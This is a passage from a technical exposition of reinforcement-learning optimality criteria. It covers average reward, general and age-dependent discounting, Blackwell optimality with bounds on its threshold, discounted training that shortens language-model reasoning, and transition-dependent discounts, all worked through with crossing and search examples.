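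According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Schweitzer had found an example of such a jump by 1968. The paper proves that jumps can occur only where a policy gives some action zero probability. Its algorithms search only among policies that give every action a positive probability. Neural networks with the usual softmax output also produce policies of this kind.

That restriction is harmless when the reward in H is 2, but not when it is 0.5. With a reward of 0.5, any policy that crosses with positive probability ends up in H and has a gain of 0.5, while a policy that never crosses has a gain of 1. The best policy is therefore outside the set that the algorithms search. The paper acknowledges this, and guarantees near-optimal results only relative to other policies that try every action.

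Discounting mostly hides the problem. Suppose H is one step away and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that crosses with probability one in a million at each step has a return of 99.995, against 100 for never crossing. The agent still ends up in H, after about a million steps, but by then the loss is discounted so heavily that it barely affects the return.

### Searching for a state that may not exist

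So far the agent has known that H exists and how far away it is. In the *search variant*, the action "search" replaces "cross". Searching always gives a reward of 0. It moves the agent from W to H with probability q and otherwise leaves it in W.

If q is above 0, an agent that keeps searching eventually finds H with probability 1, so searching has a gain of 2. An average-reward agent therefore searches whenever q is positive, even if q is one in a trillion.

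For a geometric agent, let V be the return from searching until it finds H. After each search the agent either has H, worth 2/(1 − γ), or faces the same problem again, so

V = γ[q × 2/(1 − γ) + (1 − q)V], which gives V = 2γq / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γq)].

This is more than the return from staying, 1/(1 − γ), when

q > (1 − γ)/γ.

The threshold, (1 − γ)/γ, is about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99 and about 0.0010 for γ = 0.999. It is also the interest rate that corresponds to γ, so with these rewards, the agent searches if its chance of success per step is higher than its interest rate. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) mentions the interest rate as an alternative to the discount factor.

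At the threshold for γ = 0.99, a search takes 99 steps on average, yet the same agent refuses a fixed passage of more than 68 steps. Uncertainty about the search's length makes searching more attractive because, under geometric weights, finding H some number of steps early adds more value than finding it the same number of steps late takes away.

At q = 0 the best gain drops from 2 to 1. Wang and Atia give a similar example, in which a state with no reward leads to a state with a reward of 1 that the agent never leaves. The gain is 1 if the transition probability is positive and 0 if it is zero. Problems whose solution can jump as a small parameter reaches a critical value are called *singularly perturbed*. Avrachenkov and colleagues confirmed a 2006 conjecture by Eitan Altman that the standard linear programs for discounted and average-reward problems are related by a singular perturbation.

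The jump matters in practice because, as long as every search has failed, no amount of data can show whether q is zero or just very small. After a million failed searches, a q of up to about three in a million is still plausible. If the agent's model sets q to one in a billion and the true value is 0, the agent searches forever and earns nothing, when it could have earned 1 per step. If the model sets q to 0 and the true value is one in a billion, the agent stays in W forever and forgoes a gain of 2.

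A small error near the threshold barely reduces the geometric agent's return. With γ = 0.99, an agent that believes q is 0.0102 when it is 0.0100 will search and get a return of 99.5 instead of 100. It is still vulnerable to large errors. If it believes q is 0.02 and H doesn't exist, it also searches forever and earns nothing.

One response is to plan for the worst case over a range of models, the approach that Wang and Atia study. In the search variant, this only moves the difficulty to the choice of range, because the decision depends on whether the designer included exactly zero. If the range for q runs from 0 to 0.01, the worst case is 0 and the agent stays. If it runs from one in a billion to 0.01, the agent searches, because even the worst case has a gain of 2.

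An agent that counts its steps can do better by this measure. It can search at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stay at every other step. If H can be found, the agent finds it eventually, because it never stops searching. If it can't, the searches become so rare that the average reward is still 1. This policy therefore has the best possible gain whether or not q is zero. But average reward ignores how long the agent takes to find H. If q is 0.01, the agent needs 100 searches on average, and the hundredth comes at step 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

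### Rewards postponed for ever, and streams with no average

Every finite MDP has a fixed policy that attains the best gain. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) considers arbitrary environments and reward streams, on the grounds that the real world is neither fully observable nor ergodic. Average reward has two further problems in this wider setting.

The first is endless postponement. In the last section's example, a single reward grows towards 1 the longer the agent waits to collect it. An agent with a lifetime of m steps should collect at step m. As m grows, the best time to collect gets later, and an agent that follows the limit of these plans never collects. Unlike the inconsistent agent in that example, this one sticks to its original plan, which was always to wait. Every policy here has an average reward of 0, because one reward makes no difference to an infinite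 average, so maximizing average reward doesn't rule out never collecting.

In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the loss does lower the average. An agent that works for k consecutive days is entitled to k² days of holiday, and only holidays give reward, at 1 a day. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent should work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and take off 10,000. The work period grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an immortal agent that follows the pattern works forever and gets no reward. It could have averaged 10/11 by repeating the 110-day cycle, or approached an average of 1 by gradually lengthening the cycles. Average reward would rank endless work last, so the fault lies in taking the limit of the finite-lifetime plans.

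The second problem is that the average may not exist. Hutter's example is a stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The running average keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔. The robot in the three rooms could produce a similar stream by alternating laps and rest for spells that double in length, although no fixed policy would do this. Wang and Atia handle such cases by using the lower limit of the average, ⅓ in Hutter's example, as their main criterion. In the finite models they study, the best achievable value is the same for the lower and upper limits.

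### When the average and the discounted value agree

Hutter's main result concerns discounts of any shape. Let dₖ be the weight of the reward rₖ at step k, and let Dₖ be the total weight from step k onwards, which must be finite. The *future discounted value* at step k is the weighted average of the rewards from that step on, (dₖrₖ + dₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …)/Dₖ. Hutter compared the limit of this value as k grows with the ordinary average of the whole reward stream. The discount stays fixed as k grows, so this is a different limit from letting γ approach 1.

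If the discount weights never increase from one step to the next and both limits exist, the limits are equal. This theorem holds for every bounded reward stream, in any environment. Without the condition on the weights, the limits can differ. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount puts no weight on the steps with a reward of 1, the discounted value is 0 while the average is ½.

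The average reward and the future discounted value can each converge without the other. For the alternating stream, the average is ½, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between 0.526 and 0.474. If the runs grow steadily, as in one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, the average is still ½, but the geometrically discounted value swings almost all the way between 0 and 1. The runs eventually become longer than the agent's fixed horizon, so the value at the start of a run depends almost entirely on that run. The stream with doubling runs has no limiting average, but its discounted value converges to ½ under the weights 1/(k ln² k) because they decline so slowly.

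Which case applies depends on how fast the horizon grows with age. Hutter measures the horizon by Dₖ/dₖ, which for geometric weights is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, a stream that has an average also has a limiting discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to age, a stream that has a limiting discounted value also has an average. Neither condition can be weakened, because for any non-increasing discount that violates one of them, Hutter constructs a stream for which the corresponding implication fails.

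The table also gives the number of steps ahead within which half of the remaining weight falls.

| Weight of step k | Half the weight falls within | Average exists ⇒ discounted limit exists | Discounted limit exists ⇒ average exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γᵏ | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps, at any age | No | Yes |
| Quadratic, 1/(k(k + 1)) | k steps | Yes | Yes |
| Near-harmonic, 1/(k ln² k) | about k² steps | Yes | No |

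The theorem shows that two ways of valuing the same stream agree, but this doesn't imply that two agents would choose the same stream. With a 100-step passage, an agent with γ = 0.99 stays in W and both measures of its stream equal 1, while an average-reward agent crosses and both measures equal 2. So the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent with a fixed γ to maximize average reward.

### A horizon that grows with age

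Hutter recommends the quadratic discount because it avoids choosing a horizon in advance. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. With quadratic weights, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter compares this to people of age k, who seldom plan more than k years ahead. Tying the weights to age also keeps the agent time-consistent, as the last section explained.

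In the crossing problem, the total weight from step k onwards is 1/k, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the later terms cancel. An agent that starts to cross at step k receives its first reward in H at step k + n, so the share of its remaining weight that falls after the passage is k/(k + n), which is more than half when k is greater than n. So from age 11, the agent would rather cross a 10-step passage at once than never cross.

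It does better still by waiting a little longer. If it puts off crossing from step k to step k + 1, it gains a reward of 1 at step k and loses a reward of 2 at step k + n. It should therefore cross as soon as the loss is at least as large as the gain:

2/[(k + n)(k + n + 1)] ≥ 1/[k(k + 1)], or (k + n)(k + n + 1) ≤ 2k(k + 1).

For n = 10, the agent waits at k = 23, where the left side is 1,122 and the right side is 1,104. It crosses at k = 24, where they are 1,190 and 1,200. For long passages, the two sides are equal when k + n is roughly √2 × k, so the agent crosses at about age 2.41n.

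With a 100-step passage, the agent crosses at age 241. After 10,000 steps it has collected a total reward of 19,560, close to the 19,800 of an agent that crossed at the start. If the reward at H is only 1.001 and the passage lasts a million steps, the quadratic agent still crosses, but at an age of about two billion steps. It attains the best gain in every version of the crossing problem, and it has a definite time to cross, unlike an agent that considers only gain.

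The drawback is that the agent also accepts more steps without reward as it ages. At age 24 it accepts at most 10 such steps to reach H, but by age one million it accepts about 414,000. If only a long approach keeps the agent out of an unwanted permanent state, that protection weakens as the agent ages, even though the environment stays the same. Tests on a young agent would not reveal the problem. The agent's behaviour also depends on when its step count began, so a restart that resets the count makes it short-sighted again.

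Hutter had already considered discounts of this kind in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and thought they might be sufficient for every practical need. But he was uncomfortable with limiting the horizon from the outset, since every discount introduces some time-scale, even if here it changes with age.

Lamont and colleagues tested a related discount, with weights k^(−1.01), in the simulation described in the last section, where the agent can take a reward of 4 at any step or work through six steps for 1,000. For about 100 steps the agent took only the small reward. It then alternated between the two, and finally pursued only the large one. Its total reward over 200 steps was 15,412. They attributed the change in behaviour to the growing horizon.

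The weights don't support that explanation. At the first step, the reward of 1,000 has a weighted value of about 164, while taking 4 at each of the same six steps is worth about 10, so an exact planner would have pursued the large reward from the start. The early short-sightedness probably came from the sampling planner, which Lamont and colleagues had set to explore very little. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for how such a discount changes behaviour with age, although the calculation for the crossing problem doesn't depend on the experiment.

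### The delivery robot without discounting

For the delivery robot, the safe route has a gain of 4, while always going direct has a gain of 0 because someone eventually destroys the robot. An average-reward agent therefore takes the safe route, whereas an agent with geometric discounting does so only if γ is above about 0.9992.

The agent won't take the direct route even once. A single direct trip followed by safe trips forever has a gain of 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, because the robot has a 1% chance of earning nothing from then on. Every direct trip is therefore gain-dropping, and the gain equation eliminates it before the extra points count.

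The agent's caution has no limit, just as there is no limit to what it will give up for H. Suppose the risk on the direct route is one in a billion per trip. A robot that always goes direct can then expect to earn about 90 billion points before someone destroys it. A robot on the safe route needs 22.5 billion steps to earn as much, which takes more than 700 years at one step per second. The average-reward agent still takes the safe route, which is the wrong choice for a robot that its owners will scrap after ten years.

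The preference for the safe route also depends on that route being perfectly safe. If each trip along it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the robot, every robot that keeps making deliveries is eventually destroyed, and both routes have a gain of 0. Average reward then ranks them equally, and no higher than leaving the robot idle, even though the safe route earns an expected total of about 80 trillion points and the direct route, at its original 1% risk, about 8,900.

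## Blackwell optimality: counting short-term losses without discounting the future

If every route carries some risk of destroying the delivery robot, however small, average reward ranks the routes equally, but Blackwell optimality can still distinguish them. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if there is a threshold below 1 such that the policy is discount-optimal for every discount factor from that threshold up to, but not including, 1. When the discount factor is close enough to 1, discounting hardly changes a finite total, so the routes rank by their expected total reward and the safer one ranks higher.

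The designer doesn't have to choose γ, because the definition covers a range of discount factors up to 1. In the crossing problem with a 100-step passage, crossing is best for every γ above 0.9931. Crossing is therefore Blackwell optimal, although an agent with γ = 0.99 would not cross.

### Why a finite process always has such a policy

Blackwell proved in 1962 that, in a finite process, the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, so at least one policy meets the definition. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* gives a two-step proof.

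The first step looks at how a policy's value depends on γ. The values of a fixed policy satisfy one linear equation per state: the value equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. In the crossing problem, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and crossing is worth 2γⁿ/(1 − γ), so crossing leads by

(2γⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ).

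A nonzero polynomial has only finitely many roots, so two policies either tie at every γ or swap rank finitely many times. Here they swap once, at γ = 2^(−1/n).

The second step relies on a finite process having only finitely many fixed policies that don't randomize. Across all pairs of these policies and all starting states, there is a largest γ below 1 at which two policies tie, excluding cases where they tie at every γ. No pair changes order above that point, so a policy that is optimal at one γ between that point and 1 is optimal at all of them.

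The number of swaps can be large. The same paper proves that two policies can take turns at being best on any finite number of intervals, with the boundaries wherever one likes. It also gives a small example with three options, each of which ends in an absorbing state with no reward:

- The first pays 1 immediately.
- The second pays 0, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- The third pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. It is worth exactly 1 at γ = ¾ and less at every other γ.

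The first option is best up to γ = ¼, the second is best between ¼ and ½, and the first is best again from ½ up. So the first option is Blackwell optimal. But a planner that uses γ = ¾ may return the third option, which ties with the first only at that value.

This is why the *Blackwell threshold* is defined as the discount factor above which *every* discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In the example it is ¾, even though the Blackwell-optimal policy is already optimal at ½. According to the paper, earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked this difference. The difference matters when finding a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a discounted problem.

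### Gain first, then bias, then finer differences

Blackwell also showed how discounted value is related to gain and bias. For any fixed policy,

discounted value = gain/(1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1.

For crossing, the expansion begins

2/(1 − γ) − 2n + n(n − 1)(1 − γ) − …

With n = 10 and γ = 0.999, the first three terms sum to 2,000 − 20 + 0.09 = 1,980.09, which matches the exact value to two decimal places.

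If two policies differ in gain, the first term makes the gap between their values grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so no difference in bias can offset it. Bias matters only if the gains are equal, and the remainder matters only if the biases are equal too.

Veinott's 1969 family of criteria follows this order. For d = −1, 0, 1 and so on, a policy is *d-discount optimal* if, against every other policy and from every starting state,

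lim (its value − the other policy's value)/(1 − γ)^d ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1.

When d = −1, the gap is multiplied by (1 − γ), which leaves only the difference in gain, so the criterion is average reward. Setting d = 0 adds bias as a tie-breaker, and each further increase of 1 in d adds one more term of the expansion. A policy that is optimal for every d is Blackwell optimal.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) recall in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* that, with S states, a policy that is optimal at d = S − 2 is already Blackwell optimal, so higher values of d need not be checked. They prove that a value of d proportional to the square root of S is enough if transitions are deterministic and rewards have a fixed maximum size.

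Three variants of the crossing problem show the ordering at work.

Suppose a 10-step passage and a 50-step passage, both without reward, lead from W to the same state H, which gives a reward of 2 per step. Both have a gain of 2, so the average-reward criterion ranks them equally. Their biases are −20 and −100, so a Blackwell-optimal agent takes the short one. The difference of 80 is the reward the agent would have received in H during the 40 extra steps.

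An agent that stays in W for k steps and then takes the 10-step passage has a gain of 2 and a bias of −k − 20. Each step of delay lowers the bias by 1, because the reward in W is 1 less than in H, so a Blackwell-optimal agent crosses at once. A policy that crosses with a probability of one in a million at each step also has a gain of 2, but its bias is −1,000,019.

Suppose the reward in H is only 1, the same as in W. The gains are then equal, and the biases are 0 for staying and −10 for crossing, so the agent stays. If the last step into H gives a one-off bonus, the bias of crossing is the bonus minus 10. The agent therefore crosses into H, which it can never leave, for a bonus of 11 but not for a bonus of 9. With a bonus of 10, gain and bias both tie, so the choice depends on the next term of the expansion. That term is −45(1 − γ) for crossing and 0 for staying, so the agent stays. The totals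 are the same, but most of the losses from crossing come before the bonus.

### No limit on the price of a higher gain

Blackwell optimality breaks ties between policies with equal gain, but a Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible gain. If H gives a reward of 1.001 per step and the passage lasts a million steps, crossing has a bias of about −1,001,000, but the agent still crosses, as an average-reward agent would.

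If H is a state that the designers never wanted, the tie-breaking may even make matters worse. A method that maximizes only gain may keep the agent in W for a very long time, but a Blackwell-optimal agent goes to H immediately, by the route that loses the least reward.

The criterion does protect against permanent losses. In the version where H is one step away, gives a reward of 0.5 a step and adds a bonus on entry, the bonus needed to make a geometric agent enter grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A Blackwell-optimal agent therefore stays in W, however large the bonus. With a bonus of 1,000, staying is best at every γ above about 0.9995. This protection holds only if H has a strictly lower gain than W. If H gives the same reward per step as W, a bonus of 2 is enough to make the agent enter, since it forgoes a reward of only 1 during the one-step passage.

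### Finding a Blackwell-optimal policy

One method works up Veinott's ladder. It starts with the gain and bias equations from the last section and keeps only the actions that attain the maximum in both. If more than one policy is left, it goes on to a third equation,

h(s) + w(s) = max over the remaining actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′),

where h is the bias and w is the coefficient of the next term in the expansion. In the case with a bonus of exactly 10, w at W is −45 for crossing and 0 for staying.

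*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* describes O'Sullivan and Veinott's version of this method, which solves three linear programs at each of S + 1 stages and runs in polynomial time. An older algorithm, which goes back to Smallwood in 1966, treats γ as a symbol and divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals that each have a single optimal policy. It always finishes, but nobody has proved a useful limit on how long it takes. According to the paper, neither algorithm has a known available implementation.

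The simpler method is to pick a γ above the Blackwell threshold and solve an ordinary discounted problem. In the crossing problem, the threshold for an n-step passage is 2^(−1/n), which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 1.44n steps. The horizon is about 15 steps for a 10-step passage, 145 for 100 steps and 1,443 for 1,000.

Raising γ until the policy stops changing is an unreliable way to find the threshold. With a 100-step passage, staying is the best policy at γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and the best policy changes only at 0.9931. A reliable method needs an upper bound on the threshold that can be computed from the process itself.

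Allamigeon and colleagues credit the first such limit to Andersson and Miltersen, who derived it in 2009 for two-player games, which include processes with one agent. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* derives another for every finite process with rational rewards and probabilities, regardless of which states the agent can return to. Each γ at which two policies swap rank is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. After rescaling, the polynomial has whole-number coefficients, and a theorem from number theory gives a minimum distance between any two different roots of such a polynomial. The threshold must therefore be at least that far below 1.

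The formula's limit is far too conservative to use as a setting for γ. For the crossing problem with a 10-step passage, which has 11 states, the formula puts the limit about 10^−190 below 1, while the true limit is 0.067 below 1.

Even this extreme value of γ is workable in theory, because the running time of linear programming depends on the number of digits in γ, not on the effective horizon. The reduction therefore gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Learning methods don't have this advantage. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the complexity of some methods that learn without a model of the environment grows with the cube of the effective horizon.

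### How close to 1 the threshold can be

The bounds that Allamigeon and colleagues prove are much tighter. They depend on three numbers: the number of states S, the largest reward K in absolute value when all rewards are whole numbers, and a common denominator M of all the transition probabilities. At the Blackwell threshold, the effective horizon is at most

1 + 4K × M^(S−1) × C,

where C is the number of ways to choose half of S + 1 items, rounding down, and grows roughly like 2^S. For the 10-step crossing problem this gives 7,393 steps. The true figure is 15, and the 2023 formula gives about 10^190.

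The improvement comes mostly from comparing fewer policies. A policy is discount-optimal if changing its action in any single state would not improve it, so it is enough to compare policies that differ in one state. The resulting polynomials have about half the degree of those in earlier work, and their coefficients are much smaller. The paper proves that its limits on degree and coefficients are essentially the best possible, so further progress will need either a better way of separating the roots or a different approach.

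Allamigeon and colleagues also constructed a process whose threshold really is extremely close to 1. In the start state, the agent can rest for a reward of 0 or try, for a reward of −(2K − 1), to reach an absorbing state where the reward is 1 per step. The attempt succeeds only if the agent advances S − 1 times in a row, each time with probability 1/M, and after any failure the agent is back in the start state. The effective horizon at the threshold is more than (2K − 1) × M^(S−1) steps.

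With K = 1, 31 states and a coin toss at each advance, the required horizon is over a billion steps. A geometric agent with a shorter horizon rests forever. A Blackwell-optimal agent keeps trying and loses, on average, about a billion units of reward before it succeeds. The two policies differ in gain, so a designer who wanted only the best gain would need the same horizon.

Processes without randomness have M = 1, so we learn little about them from this example. In the paper's second construction, the agent chooses between resting and going round a loop whose rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial with a root just below 1. For a fixed K, the effective horizon at the threshold can grow at least as fast as exp(c(S log S)^(1/3)), where c is a positive constant, which is faster than any power of S. The best known upper bound is about exp(c′√S log S), where c′ is another constant, and closing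 the gap between the two is an open problem. The best gain is easier to secure without randomness. Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996 that an effective horizon of 8KS³ is enough.

These bounds replace some earlier ones from an overlapping team. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) bounded the thresholds for individual rungs of the ladder, but its bounds for processes with randomness required every policy to lead to a single closed region. One of its methods also relied on a published theorem about algebraic numbers that omitted a necessary condition. Allamigeon and colleagues restored the condition and removed the single-region requirement.

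### Why precision matters

The number of states alone is not enough to bound the threshold below 1. In the two-state search variant from the last section, a geometric agent searches if q, the chance of success per step, is above (1 − γ)/γ. The Blackwell threshold is therefore 1/(1 + q), and the effective horizon at that threshold is 1 + 1/q. If q is one in a trillion, the horizon is about a trillion steps. Since q can be as small as we like, no single horizon is long enough for every two-state process.

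Rewards cause the same difficulty. If H is one step away and gives a reward of 1 + δ, the threshold is 1/(1 + δ), which approaches 1 as δ shrinks. The numbers M and K rule out such cases by limiting how finely probabilities and rewards can vary. Allamigeon and colleagues credit *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) with proving that some restriction of this kind is necessary.

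If a designer estimates probabilities as frequencies in a dataset, the data supply a denominator. The bound then applies to the estimated process, which may differ from the real one on the most important point, whether success is possible. After a million failed searches, the observed frequency of success is 0, and in a model with q = 0 the Blackwell-optimal policy is to stay. If H exists, moving γ closer to 1 won't correct this mistake.

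The worst cases may be rare in practice, at least without randomness. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) studied two-player games in which moves have deterministic outcomes. An adversary picks the game and its rewards, and then small random noise changes each reward. Their algorithm restarts policy iteration, a standard method, with γ set to 0.632, 0.865, 0.950 and so on towards 1. On average over the noise, it finishes in polynomial time. A process with one agent is a special case of these games, so the result covers the crossing problem. It doesn't cover the search variant, where moves have random outcomes. Asadi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, with random outcomes, policy iteration can take more than polynomial time even after noise is added.

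### Training language models to reason briefly

The ordering behind Blackwell optimality is useful for training language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning takes more compute, and researchers disagree about whether shortening it must reduce accuracy. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* that reasoning can be shortened up to a point without reducing accuracy.

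In their model, each step adds one *token*, a word or piece of a word. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Responses have a maximum length, so every run ends and every policy has a gain of 0. The undiscounted total is then simply the accuracy p, the probability of a correct answer. If L is the average length of the successful responses, the expected discounted reward is

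p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)] + a remainder,

and the remainder is at most a constant times (1 − γ)². Accuracy therefore takes the place of bias, and length appears in the next term.

Ayoub and colleagues' main theorem, which follows from this expansion, is that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses on average. The theorem compares only the policies the designer allows, which suits language models because they can't represent every possible policy. They also prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists whenever the allowed set is finite.

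If γ is too low, a model will sacrifice accuracy for brevity. Suppose one policy is right 95% of the time using 400 tokens and another is right 90% of the time using 200. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.9997. At γ = 0.999, which would seem high in many other settings, the less accurate policy has the higher discounted reward.

To adapt the method for training, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token, but did not discount the separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The models sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, which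 kept it from learning to stop too early. Where necessary, they adjusted the number of responses per problem so that training with and without discounting used similar amounts of text.

The table gives some of their results. Accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the first answer was correct.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
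|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| OLYMPIAD | Phi-4 | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter across all twelve combinations of model and test, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. The large rise in accuracy on AIME 2025 is weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning, because that test has only 30 problems and the rise amounts to fewer than two of them.

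The nearly equal accuracies partly result from how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model and dataset, they considered only the settings that matched or beat undiscounted training accuracy, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The experiment shows that such a setting existed and that its accuracy carried over to new problems. It doesn't show that γ was above the Blackwell threshold or that training found an optimal policy. In a further test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ reliably shortened the responses and could also reduce accuracy. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

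### When no Blackwell-optimal policy exists

The proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists assumes that there are finitely many policies and that each policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in γ. If either condition fails, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy.

The first condition can fail when there are infinitely many states. In the earlier example, a single reward grows from ½ to ⅔ to ¾ and so on until the agent collects it. The state has to record how long the agent has waited, so there are infinitely many states. The best time to collect is step 3 when γ = 0.9, step 31 when γ = 0.999 and step 316 when γ = 0.99999. Any fixed collection time becomes too early once γ is close enough to 1, and never collecting earns nothing, so no policy is optimal for all γ near 1.

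In *Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming*, Hordijk and Sladky allow infinitely many states, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under a Liapunov-type condition, they derive the expansion of discounted value and prove that Veinott's sensitive criteria are equivalent. Such conditions typically keep a process from drifting into ever more distant states.

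The ordinary crossing problem can also lack an optimal policy if the agent may use only policies that give every action a positive probability, as neural networks with a softmax output do. With a 10-step passage and a probability p of crossing at each step, the bias is −20 − (1 − p)/p. It improves as p rises towards 1, but p = 1 is not allowed, so every allowed policy is worse than some other allowed policy. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating a deterministic version of each trained model, which always chooses the most likely token. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many such versions.

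The second condition can fail when the agent plans for the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. Grand-Clément and colleagues first let the worst case be chosen separately for each state and action. The worst-case values may then not be ratios of polynomials, and they give an example in which these values oscillate as γ approaches 1, so that no policy stays optimal. Some policy always stays within any chosen margin of optimal once γ is close enough to 1. But the policies with this property are exactly the average-optimal ones, so this weaker guarantee does not break ties among them as Blackwell optimality does.

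The oscillation is unlikely to arise by accident. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the ranges are defined by simple enough functions, including the standard measures of distance between probability distributions. If the worst case may link the probabilities for different actions in the same state, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist even for ranges with flat sides and finitely many corners, and an average-optimal policy may not exist either.

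## Setting different discounts for different states or transitions

The criteria discussed so far treat a step of delay in the same way wherever it happens. A designer may want an agent that plans far ahead in its ordinary work but gives less weight to rewards in a permanent state such as H. Transition-dependent discounting allows this by giving each move from s to s′ under action a its own discount, γ(s, a, s′). If γ₀ is the discount on the first step, γ₁ the discount on the second and so on, the return is

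r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + γ₀γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

A reward's weight is the product of all the discounts applied before it, so one low discount reduces the weight of every later reward, and a discount of 0 reduces it to zero.

The best value v(s) from each state satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which relates it to the values of the possible next states:

v(s) = max over all actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ(s, a, s′) v(s′)].

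*Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that the standard results for geometric discounting still hold in a finite process if no discount exceeds some fixed number below 1. In particular, an optimal policy exists, and the agent follows one by taking an action that attains the maximum in each state.

### One formalism for tasks that end and tasks that don't

White uses these discounts to separate the task from the environment. The environment consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities, while the rewards and discounts belong to the task. Designers can then set different tasks without changing the environment.

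In White's simplest example, three states stand in a row, and the agent moves left or right for a reward of −1 per step. Moving right from the third state ends the task and returns the agent to the first state. The designer sets the discount to 0 on that transition and to 1 on all the others. The agent continues from the first state, but the rewards it receives from then on don't affect the value of its earlier actions. If every transition had the same discount below 1, the task would never end.

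A discount that depends only on the state entered can't describe the version of the task that ends. If the discount for entering the first state is 0, the task also ends when the agent moves left from the second state, away from the goal. If the discount for entering the third state is 0, the task ends one step too early.

The remedy is to add an intermediate state for each transition and attach the discount to that state. White proves that this always gives an equivalent task, but a task with n states and A actions can grow to as many as An² + n states. The row would go from 3 states to up to 21, and a process with 1,000 states and ten actions would go to up to about ten million. Learners with different discounts would also need different sets of extra states, even in the same environment.

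A discount can also be small but nonzero, which White calls *soft termination*. In one test, a taxi in a small grid had to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. Most steps gave a reward of −1. Turns carried a small extra penalty, which doubled with a passenger aboard. With a discount of 0 on the pickup, the taxi minimized its turns on the way to the passenger and ignored which way it would face afterwards. Its total reward was −8. With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approached from a better direction and its total reward was −7.7.

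White's error bounds for learning assume that each policy has only one long-run distribution over states. The crossing problem violates this assumption because an agent following the policy "stay" never leaves whichever of W or H it starts in. The condition in *Dynamic Programming* still covers the crossing problem as long as every discount is below 1.

### Deriving a discount from rational preferences

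*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* asks which discounts a rational agent could have. It considers preferences over *prospects*, each of which is a starting state together with a policy, and over lotteries whose prizes are prospects. In plain words, its seven axioms are:

1. The agent never prefers each of two prospects to the other.
2. If one prospect is no better than a second, and the second is no better than a third, the first is no better than the third.
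3. Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
4. No prospect is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it decides the matter.
5. If two policies lead to identical behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
6. The agent ranks its later plans in the same way before an action and just after it, when it doesn't yet know which state the action has led to.
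7. Changes to a policy in the ever more distant future make a vanishing difference to its value now.

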